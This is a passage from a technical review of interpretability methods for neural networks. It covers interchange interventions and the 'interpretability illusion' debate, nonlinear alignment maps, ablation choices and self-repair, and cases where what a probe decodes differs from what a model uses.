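In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the inactive part, and exchanging the whole MLP had no such effect. In the residual stream, the effect hardly changed without the inactive part. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so "inactive" there means that three of the later heads do not read it.

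Makelov and colleagues scored the directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain the result. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no information can bypass the exchange at that position, and checking a direction with evidence beyond its effect on the output.

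### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" for Makelov et al.'s results, which they regard as facts about distributed representations. They argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations.

Their example is h3 in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuinely carrying x. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). With only the second part, the exchange from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8, so 20% of the effect remains and h3 would also be an illusion by this standard.

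This calculation leaves the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define an exchange along a direction of length 1, and with that scaling the output is 5 and the whole effect remains. A footnote in the reply says that scaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The scaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because the direction (1, 1, 0) also passes it. Without scaling, (1, 1, 0) keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. Neither form of the test can separate the two directions in this network.

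Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in the small example, because rotating the hidden units makes the suspect direction look like the genuine one. In a real network, they rely on the boundaries between components. An MLP and an attention head do different jobs, so an explanation that mixes their activations is less natural.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They consider an exchange that changes the chosen name 4.2% of the time a failure to find anything. They point out that the measured change in preference can be large even when behaviour doesn't change. For example, if the exchange lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half the preference but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so it matters if exchanging just one removes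 nearly half the preference.

In another experiment, on facts such as the city where a landmark stands, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only make the model return the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences were new.

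The table's most informative row about reliance is the exchange of the whole MLP. The MLP receives the activations it has on another input, and the model doesn't move towards the other name. So in ordinary use, either the position of the name doesn't reach the answer through this MLP, or the rest of the network makes up for the exchange. Makelov and colleagues also consider that the MLP might contain two signals that cancel out, but find it unlikely that this would happen in every MLP where such a direction exists. The learned direction shows that the model can be steered from this MLP, but this doesn't establish that the model relies on it.

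### When the alignment does the computation

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map between h and the aligned variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on this map, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- there are countably many inputs;
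- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly;
- every possible answer can be produced from some activation vector at each layer;
- the network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Because h identifies the input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in a separate coordinate. After the exchange, the map converts the new coordinates back into an activation vector, which can be one that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The network only has to produce an output from that vector, since the map does the rest of the computation.

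Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned. On the task with two equalities, rotations lost most of their accuracy by the third layer, but a flexible nonlinear map reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer for the algorithm that computes both equalities. The nonlinear map still scored over 80% when the network had random weights instead of trained ones. The algorithm that copies w stayed near 50% with every map. They attribute this to the map still being too small.

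They then tried the name task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task, but the nonlinear map could align them with an algorithm that solves it. It also reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. The largest model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. A linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task, though it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

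As with Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe, a high score may reflect the part the researcher fitted rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because allowing only linear maps may miss information the network encodes nonlinearly, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even with a fixed type of map, a good alignment may not show which algorithm the network uses. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many different algorithms can align with one network.

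Several checks reduce the problem. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear map on names not used in training, its IIA was low, which suggests that it had memorised names instead of finding where the model stores their order. A network with random weights gives a baseline, because any score it reaches must come from the search. Geiger and colleagues ran this test with rotations. IIA stayed at chance in small random networks but rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input, so a linear map is not a complete safeguard.

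Success on new test inputs isn't enough to make a result convincing. Makelov and colleagues found a linear direction in GPT-2's MLP that worked on new names, and the problem appeared only when the whole MLP was exchanged. A convincing result needs a simple map, a low score on a random network, test inputs that differ from the training inputs in content, and an exchange of the whole component.

### Results on a shared benchmark

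In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain the inner workings of language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding a variable. They kept only inputs that the model answered correctly and chose the sources so that different hypotheses predict different outputs. In multiple-choice questions, for example, a model might first find the position of the right option and then look up its letter. In the source, the researchers changed both the position of the answer and the letters. If an exchange transfers the position, the model should give the letter at that position in the base, but if it transfers the letter, the model should give the source's letter.

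For addition, the proposed variable was the carried 1. For example, the base could be 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. Adding the last digits produces a carry in the base but not in the source, so after the exchange the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

The table shows IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Selected neurons" are coordinates of h chosen by a trained mask. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) re-express h as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, and a mask then selects among those features. The questions are on school science, from the ARC dataset, and the last row concerns facts about cities.

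| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carried 1, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| City's continent, Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |

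DAS usually had the highest average. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, although researchers developed SAEs to find more meaningful units. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that DAS did best, since it is the only method that uses the algorithm to build its features. It also trains them to maximise the score that the benchmark reports.

In the whole-vector column, exchanging all of h moved the answer letter perfectly in at least one layer, which shows only that h at that point determines the answer. The exchange did much worse on the answer's position because it also moves the letter. To show that a model stores the position separately, a method has to do better than the whole-vector exchange, and DAS did so by a clear margin.

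No method found convincing evidence of a carried 1. The results for Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may encode it nonlinearly. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Sutter and colleagues' result shows why a more flexible map could not either.

### Inputs for which an algorithm fits

An IIA of 75% could mean that an algorithm describes the network roughly for all inputs, or perfectly for some and not at all for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) introduce a way to tell these cases apart. They call two inputs consistent if exchanges between them succeed in both directions, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent. They then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

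They tested this on a GPT-2 model that they had trained to evaluate the formula

(a and b) or c.

At one point in the network, an alignment for the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The consistent inputs were mostly cases where "a and b" was false, so the answer was c. The network had stored c there, not the final answer. When Li and colleagues repeated the procedure for "a and b", they recovered the whole structure of the formula. They could also rule out "(a or c) and (b or c)", another algorithm that always gives the same answers.

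In a second task, Gemma-2 2B read a list of ten statements about people and drinks, then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right statement and looks up the answer there. Only 24% of all pairs were consistent with this hypothesis. It worked for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the middle ones. A classifier that used SAE features could pick out new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

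Li and colleagues select the groups for their high scores, so those scores need careful interpretation. The classifier's success on new inputs shows that the boundary is real, but a group can still score high for a trivial reason. In a third task, Li and colleagues tried to exchange the language spoken in a city in Llama-3.1 8B. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. An exchange between two English-speaking cities isn't supposed to change the language, so an exchange with no effect would score just as well. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. The high scores within each group don't show that it represents English or Spanish either.

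The other two tasks are more informative because c and the position of the statement both vary within the consistent groups, so the exchange has to change the answer in the right way.

### What exchange and deletion can each show

When researchers delete part of a model, they usually predict that performance will fall, but almost any damage can cause that. A successful exchange makes the model give a particular new answer. In the noisy example, deleting x1 left model A at chance, which could also happen if the deletion had simply broken the model. When x1 is exchanged instead, A nearly always gives the source's answer, which general damage would not cause. If the exchange passes the checks above, it shows that the later layers use the exchanged part and that they use its value as the algorithm predicts.

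An exchange can show that a model uses a part without showing that the model needs it. Suppose a third model outputs the sign of x1, but switches to the sign of x2 whenever x1 is exactly 0. Exchanging x1 has the same effect on this model as on model A. But if the researcher deletes x1 by setting it to 0, the model is still right 84.1% of the time. Both results are correct, because the model uses x1 but can often give the right answer without it.

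An exchange also can't show that a model needs a property, because the altered vector always contains some value of that property. Showing this still requires erasing the property and refitting a probe to check the erasure. In the noisy example, complete erasure showed that model B needs information about y at that layer, whereas exchanging x1 did not change B's output.

A failed exchange is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property, because the property may be spread over more of the network than the researcher exchanged. When Wu and colleagues looked for the position of the name in GPT-2's layer 8, exchanging the output of any single attention head gave an IIA of 0%, but exchanging the heads' combined output gave about 48%.

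Exchanging values also requires pairs of inputs that differ in the property and an algorithm that specifies what the output should become. Deletion requires neither, so Elazar and colleagues could erase part of speech from BERT without first deciding which word the model should predict instead.

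## How damage to an unchanged model can mislead

Running the original layers on an altered representation directly tests whether the model relies on the deleted part, but the damage can be larger or smaller than that part's own contribution. Every deletion replaces the removed value with another, and later layers respond to the replacement, which can add to the damage. The damage can also be too small if later layers compensate or the model has another copy of the same information.

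### The value that replaces the deleted one

Ablation by projection sets the component of h along a direction w to zero. A researcher could equally set it to some other constant a:

h' = h − (h·w)w + aw.

The choice of a can greatly affect the unchanged layers, which cannot adjust, but it doesn't affect a refitted linear probe, which can cancel the added vector by changing its constant b.

Researchers commonly use three replacement values when they ablate a direction, neuron, attention head or whole layer. Zero ablation inserts 0, mean ablation inserts the average over a dataset, and resample ablation inserts the value from another input chosen at random. None of these contains information about the current input. Suppose a component is 1 or 3 with equal probability and the later layers output its square. The table gives the mean squared difference between the outputs before and after ablation.

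| Replacement | Inserted value | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 at random | 32 |
| Mean | 2 | 17 |
| Best constant | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 16 |

All four replacements delete the same information, so any damage above 16 comes from the inserted value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this excess damage "spoofing". The inserted value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of h and produce activations that never occurred in training.

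Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a common scale. They pair each input with a matched input that has the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint between the component's two values, Δ is the partner's value minus the input's own, and v is the inserted value, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 inserts the partner's value. In the example, zero ablation exaggerates the signal for both groups of inputs. It gives a dose of −2 when the component was 3, which pushes towards the wrong answer, and +2 when it was 1, which pushes towards the right answer. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 here, but in real data the midpoint varies between pairs, and if a pair's two values are close together, even mean ablation can give a large dose.

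### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's solution is to fit the replacement. Let M(x) be the model's output, M(x; a) its output when the component is held at a, and L a measure of the difference between two outputs. Optimal ablation inserts

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))].

Gradient descent, starting from the mean, searches for the constant replacement that does the least damage on average, while the model's weights stay fixed. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. This includes random replacements, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, and an average is never below the smallest value in it.

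They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model chooses between two names. As a reference they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with the one it has in the same sentence with different names. This value fits the rest of the sentence well, but someone has to design sentence pairs for every task. The middle column shows optimal ablation's damage as a percentage of each method's damage, for the median attention head or MLP.

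| Method | Optimal damage as % of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100 | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the inserted value.

The choice of ablation method also affects which parts of a model seem to matter. Li and Janson used optimal ablation to remove the subject from prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored parts of the original run in GPT-2 XL to see which brought back the answer. Earlier work had removed the subject by adding random noise, which leaves some information about it. The right answer had an average probability of 30.6% normally, 12.3% after noise and 8.7% after optimal ablation. Restoring attention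 layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the probability lost to optimal ablation, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% after noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% after optimal ablation and 7.0% after noise. Optimal ablation therefore separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly. Mueller and colleagues adopted it for circuit discovery, the search for a small set of components that can do a task.

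Optimal ablation lies between a fixed and a refitted design, because the later layers keep their weights but the experimenter fits a constant to them. Retrained layers of the same architecture could imitate the original layers with that constant built in, or find something better. If training finds the best solution, then

damage from zero, mean or resample ablation ≥ damage from optimal ablation ≥ damage after retraining.

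Suppose that in the squaring example, h also contains a copy of the component that the later layers ignore. Retrained layers could use the copy and reduce the damage to 0. Optimal ablation would still cause damage of 16, because a constant carries no information about the input. Optimal ablation therefore removes the effect of a badly chosen value without letting the model use a substitute.

If zero or mean ablation does much more damage than optimal ablation, most of the damage from zero or mean ablation is spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain even with optimal ablation, because every available value may convey something to the later layers. The fitted constant may also be a value that the component never takes, like √5 in the example.

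### Activations the model never produces

Natural values can combine into an unnatural activation, as they can when input features are shuffled. Suppose the ordinary values of two coordinates fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that exchanging single coordinates has this effect for almost any shape of distribution, given enough exchanges. It also finds that three widely used methods, including distributed alignment search, produce unnatural activations.

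Such a change is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to h does not change the result. The paper recommends reporting how far an intervention moves activations in directions that affect later layers, but warns that a small distance does not guarantee normal processing.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether an intervention's distance from natural activations is a useful warning sign. They planted extra pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence but could respond to unnatural activations. Among interventions that had produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen identified those that depended on a planted pathway by switching the pathways off. When the models had to choose between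 "he" and "she", two common distance measures picked out these dependent interventions with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The dependent interventions therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones.

A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later MLP neuron within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test had an AUROC of at least 0.82 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. In the three larger models, the AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

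Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to produce a new answer, but a researcher could use the same test after a deletion. If holding the later neurons within their normal range restores much of the lost accuracy, abnormal activity, rather than missing information, caused that part of the loss. If accuracy does not recover, an unnatural combination of individually normal values could still be the cause.

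The problem seems to vary between models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention on subject-verb agreement. For that intervention, Liu and Chen had barred the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

### Later components that compensate

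The damage from a deletion can also understate how much the model uses what was deleted. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit (score) of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though a deletion can also disrupt later layers.

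McGrath and colleagues found that after they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the preferred token, and late MLPs, which normally lower that token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this compensation, but the developers of this model had not used dropout.

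Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so deleting the head improved the prediction.

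Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. The final normalisation step divides the vector by its size. Deleting a head tends to shrink the vector, so the step amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The vector shrank on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Across models, they roughly estimate that normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Researchers can remove this source of repair by keeping the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation.

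A few neurons accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons often counteract the head in the ordinary run and do so less after the head is removed. Different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so deleting a fixed list of neurons along with the head would not prevent the repair.

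Comparing a component's direct and total effects reveals compensation only when the component writes directly to the output. A component that mainly supplies information to later layers may be essential and still have almost no direct effect.

### Backups and counterweights

Compensation only sometimes makes the damage misleading. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component x, equal to the input u, and an output y = x + f. If f = −x, the output is 0 whether or not x is deleted. If instead f is 0 while x is intact and u once x is deleted, the output is u in both cases. Deleting x does no damage in either network. In the first network, this result is accurate because f cancels x even in the ordinary run, so x makes no net contribution. In the second, the result is misleading because x produces the output in the ordinary run and f replaces it only after the deletion.

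Ahmad and colleagues tested which description fits real models. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that together accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the dose in these neurons step by step and measured the contribution of components further on. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise. A component that opposes the signal all along should follow a straight line,

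contribution = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the components' contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 well. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads tested followed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the removal of opposition that was already there. However, they selected the 81 components for their effect on words related to truth and falsity, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit the pattern, so some components may still be true backups.

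Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in ordinary runs of five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. When they scaled one layer's contribution up and down in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction as the missing contribution. Opposition between layers cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it but still compensates for deleted heads.

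The small damage from deleting an opposed component therefore fairly measures its net effect, but not how much it contributes before the opposition. To distinguish opposition from a dormant backup, a researcher has to vary the signal gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did, because a single deletion shows the effect at only one signal strength.

### Why deleting one copy looks harmless

If a later component responds when either of two earlier parts is active, deleting the parts one at a time makes both look irrelevant. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement with two others and shows that restoring a part can reveal an effect that deleting it does not.

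| The later component | Delete one part | Remove both, restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Needs either part | No change | Full recovery |
| Needs both parts | Full loss | No recovery |
| Adds the parts | Partial loss | Partial recovery |

Most methods for finding circuits start from an intact run and delete parts, so they tend to miss redundant parts. Starting from a run with the parts removed and restoring them one at a time finds the redundant parts but can miss those that work only together. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore combine the two procedures.

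The damage from a single deletion can understate how much a model relies on the deleted part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name by 2.57 logits in a name task, and that deleting the three main heads that copy the name changes this preference by only 0.28 logits. Deleting these heads together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate deletions added together.

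Testing every combination of heads would take far too long. Gong and colleagues instead delete the main heads and measure how much the effect of deleting each other head grows:

growth = effect after the main heads are gone − effect in the intact model.

This ranking picked out the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they replaced the three main heads with other sets of three that did similar damage. The AUROC fell to about 0.40, so general disruption does not explain the result. When they deleted the main heads while holding the identified heads at their original outputs, the preference for the right name now fell sharply, which confirmed that those heads had been compensating.

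A head can have a large growth score even if it was active before the deletion. In Ahmad and colleagues' equation, a head's own support and its opposition to the signal can cancel at a dose of 1. Such a head would look dormant in the intact model and important after the deletion.

A researcher can also remove a whole circuit and search for another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found almost no working substitute, though it notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many components. A refitted probe is a quicker check, but it can only find copies of a property that remain in h'.

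### Temporary inactivation and permanent lesions

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they silence part of a brain. In 2015, Otchy and colleagues compared temporary inactivation with permanent lesions after which behaviour recovered. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a case in songbirds where temporarily inactivating one forebrain region disrupted behaviour indirectly, by changing activity in a downstream area. The behaviour recovered once that area had readjusted. The temporary test had therefore exaggerated the role of the silenced region.

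Recovery can also hide a real contribution, because another area may take over. For example, two brain areas can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that animals that permanently lose one area have only temporary difficulty, while animals that lose both have lasting deficits. Someone who examined only recovered animals with a single lesion might conclude that neither area mattered. Substitution can also be immediate. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on mice in which silencing hippocampal neurons that had been active in one environment activated a different, previously quiet group.

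Ablating part of a network without retraining it resembles temporary inactivation of a brain region. The network's activations can respond immediately, as they do in self-repair, but its weights can't adapt. Retraining the later layers after the ablation resembles testing an animal once it has recovered from a lesion. If performance returns, the deleted part may have been needed only to keep later activity in its normal range, or the retrained layers may have learned to use something else.

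The songbird result suggests letting a system readapt a little before testing it. Optimal ablation does this for a network by correcting a badly chosen constant, but it does not retrain the later layers to use another copy of the information. If it removes most of the damage, the original ablation mainly disturbed the later layers. If the damage persists until the later layers are retrained, they had relied on information that a constant could not replace, and retraining gave them another way to do the task.

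Further training can also alter the compensation a researcher is trying to measure. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained GPT-2 further on the name task and found that self-repair of one important head grew steadily at first, then changed abruptly. A deletion may therefore look harmless after retraining because of compensation that the original model did not have.

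## Trained models in which decodability and use come apart

Several recent studies have measured both what a probe can decode from a trained network and what the network uses. Most fitted probes only to the unaltered activations h. In a separate test, they changed the activations and ran the rest of the model with its weights fixed, but they did not refit a probe to the changed activations h'. If an intervention has no effect, their probe scores therefore can't show whether the property is still decodable from h'.

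### Decodable but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and in the standard design the final classifier reads only this token. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy on test images. For each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the count from an object token, a background token or the CLS token. To test whether the model used a token's activation, they copied it from one image's run into the same layer of another's, with the model's weights fixed, and checked whether the model's count changed.

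In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying those tokens no longer changed the model's answer. In the last layer, this follows from the architecture, because object tokens have no remaining route to the classifier. In the layers just before it, attention could still carry the count from the object tokens to CLS, but Huang and Chang suggest that it no longer does. Copying the tokens of one object tests this only weakly, since the other tokens still contain the old count. Exchanging all the patch tokens at once would be a stronger test.

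The CLS token gave a similar result earlier in the network. Probes read the count from it with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. The likely reason is that later layers keep writing to CLS from patch tokens that still belong to the other image. The null result in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the model ignores what CLS contains there.

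In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's output. They used a published truth probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with prompts that told the model to judge statements incorrectly. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

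Deleting 16 of the features shared by the two rankings changed 13% of the model's answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changed for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The next table compares sets of 16 features, including one chosen by how much each feature contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on the feature's activation as well as its direction.

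| Deleted features | Answers changed, % | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's weights | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The first row limits what the title can mean. The features that contributed most to the probe's reading also had the largest effect on the model, about as large as the effect of deleting the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1% of answers. A feature can match the probe's weights closely and still contribute little because it is rarely active. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion, which Tiwari and colleagues also draw, that a probe's weights alone don't identify the features a model uses, but they don't show that the model ignores what the probe decodes.

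The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False". Feature activations in a sparse autoencoder are normally never negative, so deleting features always subtracts their directions, which could push every answer towards "False" whether or not the statement is true. Replacing each feature's activation with its average would help separate that push from a loss of information. The probe was not refitted after the deletions, so nobody knows whether a new one could still have decoded truth.

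### Used but hard to decode

The counting model showed the opposite mismatch in its middle layers. Suppose one image contains objects A and B, and another contains only A. Copying A's token from the first run into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. Since A was in both images, its token must have contained something about the rest of the image, but linear probes on object tokens predicted the total count poorly in these layers.

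Tests with more objects suggest that the token contained only a rough signal. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's tokens from an image of three objects into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 at two of the middle layers but never to 3. With four objects in the source, copying the tokens of the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 at most.

Their conclusion that the model uses weakly decodable tokens depends on the probes they trained. Those probes had to distinguish ten counts from vectors of 768 numbers, with only 750 training images. The exchange was an easier test, since it only had to move the model's answer from one count towards another. A nonlinear probe, or one trained to detect whether other objects are present, might have done much better. The exchange also replaced the whole token, so it doesn't show which of the token's contents changed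 the answer. All the results come from one trained model, and the exchanges used 20 image pairs.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* provides a second example, from models that handle both images and text. For each model, the paper computed the difference between the average text and image representations and deleted that direction while the model answered questions in text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5% and raised accuracy on a logic task by 2 points. Yet a probe restricted to this direction distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

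The paper takes this as evidence that the direction with the most effect isn't the most decodable one, but the two tests concern different properties. The probe had to identify which of two tasks a prompt belonged to. Deleting the direction affected answers about coloured objects and, in this model, hardly changed navigation. A fair comparison would probe for the information needed to answer the coloured-object questions.

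### Mismatches between layers and pathways

The perfect probe scores at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B have the same problem. That probe also separated navigation prompts from logic prompts, which can be done from words such as "left" and "forward" alone. Its score therefore gives no information about where the model tracks position.

Deletion had a much more local effect. At layer 5 it lowered navigation accuracy from 42.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy on the logic task by 5.6 points. In a separate run, deletion at layer 20 had no clear effect. The model clearly depends on the direction at layer 5, but losing spatial information can't fully explain the drop in navigation accuracy. The task asks whether a route returns to its starting point, so a model with no information about the route could still be right about half the time by guessing. After the deletion, the model must often have given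 unusable answers or been systematically wrong.

A recovery test supports the same conclusion. In another run, deleting the direction at layer 5 caused a 13.2-point drop, and adding a fixed amount of it back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of those points. Adding random directions of the same size recovered 6.8 points on average, with wide variation. A fixed vector contains no information about the route, so much of the damage probably came from disturbing later layers.

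The paper also trained probes on navigation prompts alone, to predict whether a route ended ahead of its start or behind it. Across ten models, these probes were between 82.5% and 90.4% accurate, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The probe for Emu3 reached 90.4%, although Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the same questions correctly. The paper concludes that Emu3 has the information and fails to use it. However, in every model except Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, the probe was most accurate at the embedding layer, before the model could have worked out a route, so the probe may have relied on some simpler cue in the prompt.

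BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, and the paper computed a direction for each. At layer 27, a probe using only the understanding direction was 72.9% accurate, well above probes using random directions. Deleting that direction in the late layers did not harm spatial tasks more than control tasks. Deleting the generation direction lowered accuracy by 16.8 points more on spatial tasks than on control tasks, but at the same strength it also lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 53.6 points.

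In the understanding pathway, deleting 16 directions lowered scores by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 on control tasks. The damage was not selective, but the model evidently uses that subspace for both kinds of task. The paper draws the same conclusion and describes the spatial information as entangled with general abilities. The experimenters did not fit a new probe after any of the deletions. Probes using the full representation had been at least 99.9% accurate, so the property may well have remained decodable after a single direction was deleted.

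### Mismatches during training

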